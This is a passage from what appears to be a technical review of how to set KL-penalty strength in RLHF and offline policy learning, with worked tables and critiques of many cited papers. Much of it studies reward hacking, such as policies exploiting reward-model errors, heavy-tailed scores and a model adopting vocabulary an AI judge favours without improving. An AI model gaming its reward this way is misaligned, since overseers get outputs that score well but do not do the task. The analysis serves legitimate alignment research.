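The right-hand side is the best handicap and equals 0.031 when p = 80%. With that handicap, the shop errs on 16% of queries, compared with 25% without a penalty and 20% if it always uses A.

| Share of queries where A is better | Best handicap | Errors | Errors if the shop always uses A | Best handicap with four times the logs | Errors |
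|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 9% |
| 65% | 0.014 | 23% | 35% | 0.003 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.031 | 16% | 20% | 0.008 | 7% |
| 95% | 0.066 | 5% | 5% | 0.017 | 3% |

No handicap helps if each algorithm is better half the time, however noisy the logs are. If A is better on 95% of queries, the original logs add almost nothing to the default.

The KL penalty has the same handicap if the default uses A with probability p and β = s²/(2d), here 0.0225. The default then represents the belief about A, β represents the noise, and the KL policy uses B with exactly the posterior probability that B is better. Because the policy samples from these probabilities, it sometimes uses the algorithm that is less likely to be better, and it errs on about 24% of queries. To reduce this to 16%, the shop must either always use the algorithm that is more likely to be better, or keep the same handicap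 but combine a much smaller β with a more extreme default. The best KL setting on the real shopping logs also combined a small β with an extreme default.

The shop can read s from its logs. If it has many queries, it can pool them to estimate d and p. The average of g² is d² + s², and the average of g is −(2p − 1)d. In the example these averages are 0.0013 and −0.012, which give d = 0.02 and p = 80%. A thousand queries are enough to estimate p to within a few percentage points.

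This calculation fails if something other than the algorithms shifts the estimates. Suppose B was in use during a busy season, which added 0.01 to all its estimates. The same averages would then give a p of 56% and a handicap of 0.007. The right handicap would be 0.041, because it would also have to cancel the seasonal increase.

### Held-out data

Designers who have no reliable values for d and p usually try several strengths. They fit a policy at each strength on one part of the data, score the policies on a second part, keep the best one and measure it once on a third. This requires one fit per strength and leaves less data for fitting.

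The third part is necessary because choosing the penalty strength with the highest score brings back the winner's curse. Neighbouring strengths produce similar policies, so their errors are correlated, which reduces this upward bias. With ten equally good policies and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of scores, the bias is about 0.49 standard errors, compared with 1.54 if the scores were independent.

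The best handicap is proportional to s², which halves when the data double. So if the shop tunes λ on half of its logs and then refits the policy on all of them, it should halve λ.

There are often too few held-out data to tell which penalty strength is best. Suppose 10% of searches lead to a purchase and a penalty raises purchases by 0.2%, the size of gain in the second shopping test. A live trial would need about 18 million searches for each policy to make that gain twice its standard error. When the scores are too close to distinguish the strengths, a sensible convention is to use the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. More held-out data do not help with errors that are also in the training data, such as those caused by the busy season or by a bias common to all labellers.

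### Scoring a policy on another policy's records

Logs record what happened under the old policy, so scoring a new policy on them requires a correction, such as the probability ratios that Weisenthal and colleagues use. The ratios take almost no computation, but the score becomes very noisy when the two policies differ a lot.

For example, a shop might have used B for 5% of searches, chosen at random, and made a sale on 10% of searches overall. If it always used B, it would make a sale on 8%. The score for always using B counts each purchase after B 20 times (100% divided by 5%) and leaves out purchases after A. With 1,000 held-out searches, this score has a standard error of 0.04, compared with less than 0.01 for the old policy's own sales rate. Always using B would therefore score higher than the old policy about 30% of the time, even though it is worse.

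A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the old one, which makes its score noisier. The highest of several scores tends to be a noisy one, so choosing by score alone favours penalties that are too weak. Subtracting a standard error from each score before comparing them reduces this tendency.

### A rule for clinical policies

Weisenthal and colleagues argue that the right trade-off between improving the estimated outcome and changing few weights depends on the decision. A doctor who prescribes a fairly benign blood pressure drug to an outpatient can watch its effect over time, so a new policy might reasonably change many weights. In intensive care, where a mistake can kill within minutes, they would accept a smaller gain from a policy that changes very few.

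Their rule for λ needs two numbers from the clinicians. One is the minimum acceptable policy value, which can come from guidelines or be some number of standard errors above the value of current practice. The other is a target for how many weights may change. Among the λs whose policies reach the minimum value, the rule picks the one whose number of changed weights is closest to the target, or the largest λ if there is a tie.

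For example, suppose the minimum is a final blood pressure of 59 and the target is one changed weight:

| λ | Estimated blood pressure | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 9 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 59.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 59.1 | 1 |
| 8 | 57.5 | 0 |

The rule picks λ = 5, although λ = 1 has the highest estimate.

Choosing the strength mostly takes clinicians' time, since the computer only has to fit one policy per strength. Weisenthal and colleagues concede that counting the changed weights may be a crude measure of the stakes, because one large change to the weight on blood pressure can alter more treatments than three small changes elsewhere. A policy can also pass the minimum value by chance. If no policy is really better than the doctors', a single estimate exceeds their value by two standard errors about 2% of the time, but with 20 independent tries there is a 37% chance that at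 least one does. The real figure is lower because estimates at neighbouring strengths are far from independent, but it is still safer to check the minimum on a fresh set of patients.

### A budget for the divergence

With a KL penalty, the designer can set the largest acceptable divergence K and adjust β during training to meet it. A simple controller measures the divergence every few steps, doubles β when the divergence is well above K, and halves β when it is well below. This needs no extra training runs. But the divergence starts at zero, so the controller may halve β many times before the policy has moved much, leaving the penalty very weak when it is first needed. A lower limit on β prevents this.

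*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* connects the budget to the amount of preference data. In its model, the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction q of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons, no policy within the budget can beat the default by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2qM)\}} .$$

The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about any others. About 2qM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is unlikely to exceed the average by more than this limit. A larger budget therefore gains nothing and gives training more room to exploit errors in the reward model.

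For 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand does. Nobody knows q for a real data set, so the formula is more useful for rescaling a budget that already works. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising that budget by at most 2.3 nats. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance in experiments where models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

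When rewards under the default are normally distributed, a budget of K corresponds to β = σ/√(2K). If q is one, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million then lowers β only from 0.19σ to 0.18σ. In the shop, quadrupling the logs cut the best β to a quarter. β fell more there because the extra logs concerned the same two algorithms, whereas extra comparisons for a language model are mostly about responses that nobody had compared before.

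Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, compared a KL budget with choosing by validation score. Their default was a simulated robot's existing policy, which they treated as fixed. They combined it with a second policy trained for a new goal, giving the default a weight of α. For the action the robot actually takes, this is the same as a KL penalty with β = α/(1 − α). These are the results for HalfCheetah over three goals, where the available gain is the difference between the default and the best α:

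| Rule | α chosen | β | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.1 nats | 0.80 | 4 | 30–35% |
| Budget of 0.3 nats | 0.50 | 1 | 56–66% |
| Budget of 0.5 nats | 0.30 | 0.43 | 68–78% |
| Budget of 1.0 nats | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Best validation score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |

Total return varied by less than 1% across all the settings, so Hossain and colleagues are right to call the budget rule near-optimal by that measure. But the tight budgets lost most of the possible gain.

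The test also could not show that a penalty was too weak, because the weakest setting chosen was always the best. A rule that favours weak penalties therefore looked perfect. The scores came from a learned value model. In simulator runs of the same robot, mixing in the second policy made no clear difference for any of the three goals. On six harder data sets, also in the simulator, the best α was at least 0.7 in 12 of 18 cases. I take these results as support for checking a chosen strength outside the model that selected it, not as evidence that either rule works.

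A budget also doesn't control where the policy diverges. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, 10 nats were sometimes enough to make a teacher fall silent. Hossain and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on a walking robot, and no finite one was safe for one of its goals. With α = 0.9, the policy scored 78 on that goal, compared with 4,920 for the default alone, because small changes in the robot's movements made it fall.

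### Weakening the penalty during training

Annealing starts with a strong penalty and reduces it on a schedule. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, studied it for simulated robots that first learn from recorded data and then practise, without access to the old recordings. The default is the policy at the start of practice. After t steps the strength is

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{t}{T}\Big),$$

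so the penalty disappears after T steps. On three tasks, they compared this schedule with a constant β and with no penalty. Without a penalty, performance collapsed early in practice. A constant β prevented the collapse but could hold back later improvement, especially when the starting policy was mediocre. The schedule most consistently avoided both problems.

Their analysis suggests using a longer annealing schedule (a larger T) the better the default policy is, because each step spent near the default loses roughly the difference in performance between it and the best possible policy. Annealing adds a second setting to tune. It also did little for policies that started with a low success rate, since they had little to lose, and in one large maze the robot never improved on its starting policy.

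The robots practised with the real reward, so their value estimates could improve as the penalty faded. A language model that trains against a fixed reward model has no such correction, so reducing β to zero removes the protection against the reward model's errors without fixing them.

### Penalising only the doubtful samples

The penalty can also vary between samples. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained image generators and applied the KL penalty only to images whose reward looked suspicious. They ranked the images in each batch by the training reward and by two other reward models. They treated an image as uncertain if it ranked much higher on the training reward than on the other two, and penalized only about the most uncertain 10%. They also reset the default from time to time and, in the full method, gave larger updates for good images that differed from the rest of their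 group.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps. The training reward, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the objects named in the prompt. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| β = 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| β = 0.01 on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
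| β = 0.04 on uncertain images, with resets | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| The same, with larger updates for diverse images | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty kept the full gain in the training reward and avoided much of the damage. HPSv3 still ended below its starting value, while the ordinary penalty at β = 0.01 raised it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selecting images, because the selective runs included resets.

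The method needs two extra reward models, which were small here. He and colleagues say that it may not scale to video. It will also miss any error that the reward models share, since an image that exploits the error ranks highly on all three. Their evaluation is also less independent than it may appear, because two of the scores they report as unseen come from the models that selected the images to penalise.

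### Coefficients in language model training

Published experiments with language models use values of β from about 0.001 to 1. These values are hard to compare because rewards that are ten times larger need a β ten times larger for the same effect. GRPO, a common algorithm, also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, so the effective strength of the penalty varies between prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, setting β = 0.04 in GRPO is like using β = 0.02 with undivided rewards on a problem that the model solves half the time, and β = 0.004 on one that it solves 1% of the time. With a learned reward, the division makes the penalty weakest relative to the reward when the responses have nearly equal scores, which is when the differences are most likely to be noise. He et al. found that removing the division reduced the damage to image quality even without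 a penalty.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (October 2026) show in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* how much the best β can depend on the task. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on problems with several right answers, using β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They measured how often at least one of eight attempts was right and how often two right answers differed. As an alternative to the penalty, they stored one example of each kind of right answer the model found and kept training on all of them equally.

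| Task | Method | At least one of eight right | Two right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan (choosing ingredients under constraints) | β = 0.3 | 83% | 93% |
| PantryPlan | Stored answers | 80% | 56% |
| MathIR (algebra) | β = 0.3 | 21% | 10% |
| MathIR | Stored answers | 82% | 4% |

On PantryPlan, the strongest penalty did better than the stored answers on both measures, and an even stronger one might have done better still. On MathIR, the same penalty removed most of the accuracy. In graph colouring, every β tested gave a worse combination of accuracy and variety than the stored answers.

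A likely reason is the quality of the default. At β = 0.3, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by 28, which raises a 50% success rate to 97% but a 1% rate to only 22%. Before training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B got at least one of eight attempts right on 88% of PantryPlan problems and 23% of MathIR problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues also note that the penalty can preserve only the variety the default already has. On PantryPlan, the default's right answers differed 91% of the time. A designer who trains on a mixture of tasks should therefore consider a separate β for each.

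Some designers use no KL penalty. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three successors to GRPO (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) omit it on the grounds that it may keep the model too close to the default to reason well. Omitting it also avoids running the default on every response, and a reliable answer checker leaves little reward error to guard against. But DAPO changed several other parts of the algorithm too, so its better scores are weak evidence about the penalty. Overfitting remains a problem without the penalty. Lu and colleagues, who also omit it, trained on 8,500 mathematics problems and used varied wording and formats for the instructions as a regulariser. This substantially delayed the collapse they saw with GRPO and DAPO.

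### Why theorems about sample size do not choose β

A KL penalty can greatly reduce the data needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Without a penalty, getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) that a penalty reduces this to the order of 1/(βε) once ε is small enough, when decisions have no later consequences. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring other factors.

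The reason is visible with two actions. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β times its divergence from the best penalised policy. If that policy takes one action with probability u, and the estimated difference between the actions is wrong by a small amount e, the shortfall is approximately

$$\frac{u(1-u)\,e^2}{2\beta}.$$

Halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy completely from one action to the other, and the loss can be as large as the error.

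However, ε measures the shortfall on the penalised objective, which depends on β. Suppose B is better by 0.02, the default uses each algorithm equally often, and β = 0.1. The best penalised policy then uses B for only 55% of searches. The shop can learn that policy from few logs, but it will use the worse algorithm for the other 45%. A larger β always reduces the data required, and an infinite β requires none, because the best penalised policy is then the default. The theorems therefore give the amount of data needed for a chosen β, but not which β to choose.

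The advantage disappears if the goal is a high reward measured without subtracting the penalty. By the argument behind Tiapkin and colleagues' bound, the loss in reward is at most ε + β ln(1/π₀), where π₀ is now the default's probability of the best action. Keeping the second term as small as ε requires β = ε/ln(1/π₀). With that β, 1/(βε) becomes ln(1/π₀)/ε², which grows as fast as the requirement without a penalty as ε shrinks.

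When decisions have later consequences, the results depend even more on β. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for a simple learning rule that uses only the penalty, but the bound contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps and β = 1, that factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Adding pessimism, which lowers the estimates of rarely tried actions, removes the factor.

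*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed to reach a target error ε must grow at least as fast as 1/(ε max{ε, β}), where β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore gives no advantage once β is below ε. Liu also found a method that matches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4/(1 − γ) and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a penalty that strong, the best policy can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 2.04, even if one action leads to the highest possible reward forever and the other leads to none.

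## Recognising a penalty that fails or does harm

The training reward alone cannot show whether a penalty is working, because it rises both when the policy improves and when the policy exploits errors in the reward (reward hacking). A designer should also plot held-out performance, the KL divergence in both directions, and the variety of the policy's outputs. The best β differs between tasks, so each task needs its own plots.

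Held-out performance should be measured on new problems and, if the training reward is a learned score, with a different scorer as well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that testing on new problems with the same judge can reveal memorisation but not a shortcut that works on every case. In one commercial system, a change to a model's instructions raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

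Training already produces the samples needed to estimate reverse KL. For forward KL, the designer can save a few hundred of the default's responses before training and compute how probable they are under each checkpoint. As a simple measure of variety, the designer can count the different right answers, or methods, in eight attempts at the same problem.

| What the plots show | Likely cause | What to try |
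|---|---|---|
| Held-out performance rises, then falls while the training reward keeps rising | The policy has reached responses that the reward overrates | Stop at the peak, strengthen the penalty or change its form |
| Held-out performance falls from the start, at a small KL | The reward overrates something the default often does | Repair the reward |
| The average reward jumps while KL hardly moves | A few responses have enormous scores | Inspect those responses and cap the reward |
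| Forward KL climbs and variety falls | The policy is losing kinds of solution | Train on some of the default's right answers, or reward variety |
| Everything is flat and KL is near zero | The penalty is too strong | Lower β or improve the default |
| KL and the gradients explode | The default is too certain, or the KL estimator is unstable | Widen the default or correct the estimator |

Rudner and colleagues found the last pattern with overconfident defaults for robots.

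### Errors on rare and on common responses

Wahi shows the first two patterns in an example with five possible outputs and two proxy rewards:

| Output | Default probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two outputs that the default rarely produces. Proxy B overrates the most common one. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives these results:

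| β | KL with A | Score from A | True reward with A | KL with B | Score from B | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

With proxy A, the true reward more than doubles before it falls, whereas with proxy B it falls from the start and the best β is infinite. A KL divergence of about 0.22 accompanies a large improvement with proxy A and a serious loss with proxy B, so a small KL divergence is not evidence that the policy is still good.

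A designer can test for the second problem before training. When β is large, the change in true reward is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{proxy reward},\ \text{true reward}),$$

the covariance of the two rewards over the default's own responses. It is +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. Having experts grade a few hundred default responses gives an estimate of it. If the estimate is clearly negative, training on that reward will do harm even under a strong penalty. A positive value only says that the first steps will help, as proxy A demonstrates.

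Wahi also shows that if the proxy's error always lies in a range of width M, moving away from the default adds at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ to the average overestimate. For proxy B at β = 0.2, this bound is 0.32 and the actual increase is 0.22. The bound limits how much worse the proxy's error can get, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

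The rise and fall under proxy A matches the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton made well known in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Like Ackermann and colleagues later, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As the policy moved away from the default, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then declined. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect on that score was similar to that of stopping training early. They cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

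The table for proxy A suggests why. Changing β moves the policy along a single curve without changing the height of the peak. A designer with a trustworthy held-out score can stop training at the peak. Without such a score, a penalty at least limits how far training goes, but the designer has to guess β instead of a stopping time.

Later experiments got better results by changing the penalty. When Ackermann and colleagues reset the default during training, the gold score was higher than in an ordinary run with a similar training reward. Changing the form of the penalty can also help, particularly against rare errors.

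### Rare responses with enormous scores

A reward distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the default policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the default arbitrarily close to zero.

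For example, suppose that a worthless response gets a score of t by mistake, that the default produces it with probability $t^{-2}$, and that training raises this probability to $t^{-0.8}$:

| Mistaken score t | Default probability | Trained probability | Gain in average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 thousand | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.063% | 6.3 | 0.006 |
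| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0016% | 15.8 | 0.00025 |

When a policy exploits a scoring error, the divergence is roughly the probability it gives the wrongly scored behaviour, times the logarithm of that probability's ratio to the default policy's. The logarithm grows much more slowly than the score, so the more extreme the error, the smaller the penalty for the same gain in score. True quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the default nearly all the time. No finite β solves the problem, because the penalised objective has no upper limit.

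The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token strings. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

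A later search looked for strings that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best string found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, yet it would raise the average score by only about 0.03. These two models therefore appear light-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse strings, and other reward models may differ.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it also makes the policy treat all outcomes beyond the cap as equal, which is dangerous if extreme outcomes can happen. A trading system with capped rewards gets the same reward for a huge loss as for a large one if both exceed the cap.

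Light tails alone are not enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as β falls, provided that it is unbounded above, that it and the errors both have light tails, and that the errors are independent of it. In practice, errors probably do depend on quality. In their counterexample, true quality has a standard normal distribution under the default policy. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored accurately. The errors average zero at every level of quality. At β = 0.5, true quality averages 0.5, compared with 2.0 if the errors were independent. As β falls further, the average levels off at 1 (the paper gives 0, which appears to be a slip). The highest scores go mostly to responses of near-average quality with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this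 general kind explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality decline even though reward models look light-tailed.

### The chi-squared penalty

Tang and colleagues' bound on reward error depends on the ratios π/π₀, which can be huge even when the KL divergence is modest. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) therefore penalise the average ratio, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_0]$, which is the chi-squared divergence up to constants.

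They combine it with a KL penalty. If w is the ratio π/π₀ for a response with reward r, the best policy satisfies

$$w+\log w=\frac{r-c}{\beta},$$

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. With KL alone, the left side would be just log w. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL alone allows ratios up to $e^{1/\beta}$, and the combined penalty allows at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, these limits are 22,000 and 11.

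Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The default gives a mediocre response a probability of 50%, a rare good one 0.05%, a rare bad one 0.05%, and a common bad one 49.9%. (These are the probabilities when their parameter n is 1,000.) The true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. With 1,000 labelled pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any pair. The reward model may then confuse the two and give the rare bad response a score of 1. Solving for the best policy under this mistaken reward gives:

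| β | Rare bad response, KL alone | True reward, KL alone | Rare bad response, combined penalty | True reward, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

If the designer tunes β perfectly, the two penalties give similar true rewards here, 0.47 and 0.50. The combined penalty mainly helps when β is too small. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues show that no β prevents DPO from failing.

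The training method χPO changes one line of DPO by replacing each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm and clipping the result. The number of labels it needs provably depends on how well the default covers the policy one hopes to match, rather than every possible policy. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and such a guarantee is provably impossible for any method under general preferences.

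In a test on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4o judged the trained models against a baseline. These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

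The best results are practically equal, but χPO deteriorates much less when β is too small or training goes on too long, partly because its penalty is stronger at the same β.

The chi-squared penalty's cap on probability ratios also limits how much the policy can improve. If the trained policy can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as the default does, then a problem the default answers correctly 1% of the time can reach at most 11%. The penalty suits an untrustworthy reward and a default that is already fairly good, but it is a poor choice when a reliable checker is available and right answers are rare.

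### Lost solutions and stagnation

Performance can decline even when the reward has no errors. In *ARMOR*, a program checked Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to mathematics problems. The training reward rose steadily, but validation scores improved at first and then fell. The team then made the best checkpoint the default and continued training the model with different penalties. They measured average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

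The penalty only delayed the fall when β was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and at β = 1 it prevented the fall by halting learning. Using the original model as the default made performance deteriorate quickly. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which reverse KL stabilises training but limits exploration.

After 100 further steps, larger values of β had cut the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less. Suppose the default policy uses four methods equally often, and the trained policy uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each. The reverse KL is 1.2 and the forward KL is 2.1. If the other three methods fall to 0.01% each, the reverse KL rises only to 1.38, but the forward KL rises to 5.5. The reverse KL cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, even if the policy abandons the three methods completely. At β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore at most 0.14, which is small compared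 with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

The main experiments put the K3 estimator in the loss, and its gradient differs from that of reverse KL. But the same pattern appeared with a squared log-ratio, which has the right gradient on fresh samples, so the choice of estimator does not explain the failure.

*ARMOR* adds one of the default's right answers to each group of training responses, and optimises a mixture of the policy and the default instead of the policy alone. This stopped the decline and improved results on competition problems for two base models. The method skips any problem for which it finds no right answer from the default, so it cannot use the problems that are hardest for the default.

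### Would another divergence keep more solutions?

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing reverse KL with other divergences, so that training on checkable answers doesn't lower the chance of success over several attempts. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that even perfect training would lose variety, because the optimum itself lacks it. Their first reason is that a small β turns slight differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward higher by 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Their second reason is that answers with equal rewards keep their default ratio, so lowering β never makes a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one.

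A policy can still collapse in practice under a KL penalty, because the penalty can leave an action with a probability too small to matter. In the earlier example with three responses, the first falls from 60% to 0.03% at β = 0.1, and eight attempts would almost never include it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every action the default can take keeps a positive probability.

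Changing the penalty to forward KL is not a sure cure either. For a reward r, the best policy is then

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\nu-r(a)},$$

where ν makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this gives probabilities of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88, compared with 0.00, 0.02 and 0.98 under reverse KL. More of the variety survives, but as β falls the policy still concentrates on the highest reward, and answers with equal rewards still keep the default's ratio.

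Direct evidence on forward KL is mixed. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random.

Other remedies change what training aims at:

- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the default rarely gives. If one right answer is nine times as common as another in the default, the rarer one needs a bonus of β ln 9 to become equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality, for language models and for models that design molecules.
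- Dymetman suggests minimising the forward KL from the default conditioned on being right, which is a distance to the target and not a penalty for leaving the default. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates a similar distance within each group of sampled answers.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. A KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near the default, since it no longer has to fight the pressure to collapse.

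Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy fell suddenly late in training in models from the Qwen and Phi families. This happened under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and also when GRPO had a KL penalty or one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. They also prove that a fixed penalty fails once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, β. If two strategies start out equally likely and β = 0.1, a lead of 0.46 is enough to give the better one 99% of the probability.

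One warning signal needs no test problems. It is an index calculated from the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. For a set of responses to the same problem, the index is the squared length of the sum of these gradients, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It is about 1 when the responses are unrelated and rises as they become alike. Measurements on models before reinforcement learning gave an alarm level of 1.013. In a GRPO run, the index passed this level early in training, well before accuracy fell, so an alarm is a reason to check the variety of solutions but not necessarily to stop training.

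The paper's own remedy uses prompts that suggest different methods to the model and balances how fast each method improves. It raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines.

### Does cautious early training make later reward hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on recorded preferences, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on its own responses, with rewards from three small reward models, and tracked its true accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of harm rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

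The evidence is weak because the penalty in the second stage was also proportional to β, so the three runs differed in both stages. Also, three values fall into rising order by chance one time in six.

The measure of harm is also unreliable. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtracts the true ratio from the proxy ratio, and adds up only the positive gaps. In the run with the smallest β, the gap reached about minus three million. A negative gap means true accuracy grew more than the proxy relative to its starting value, which is the opposite of reward hacking. A gap this large would arise if the first accuracy reading was zero, because the formula would then divide a later accuracy of about 36% by a tiny constant.

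The measurements also don't support the proposed explanation that a large β makes the policy less varied and pushes it towards responses the reward models score unreliably. Entropy was almost the same in all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative version became slightly more varied in the second stage. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two. The paper's main text states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the reverse. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, which is worth following up. A fair test would keep the second-stage penalty fixed, vary only the first-stage β, and repeat each run several times.

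### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) objects that staying close to a default suppresses useful improvement and hides the question of what the policy should optimise. Proxy B supports this objection because no value of β makes its reward worth training on, while correcting its score for one common output would.

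One alternative to the penalty assumes that the true rewards may differ from the proxy by up to a set amount. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy for the same true rewards. Its gold score on held-out prompts peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more familiar robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. Stopping at the peak still requires a held-out score, and choosing the assumed size of the error is much the same problem as choosing β.

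The case for keeping a KL penalty is that designers can correct only the errors they find. The bounds on overestimation apply even to errors that nobody has noticed, as long as those errors are not too extreme. The penalty is also easy to combine with a better reward model, a cap on rewards or early stopping.

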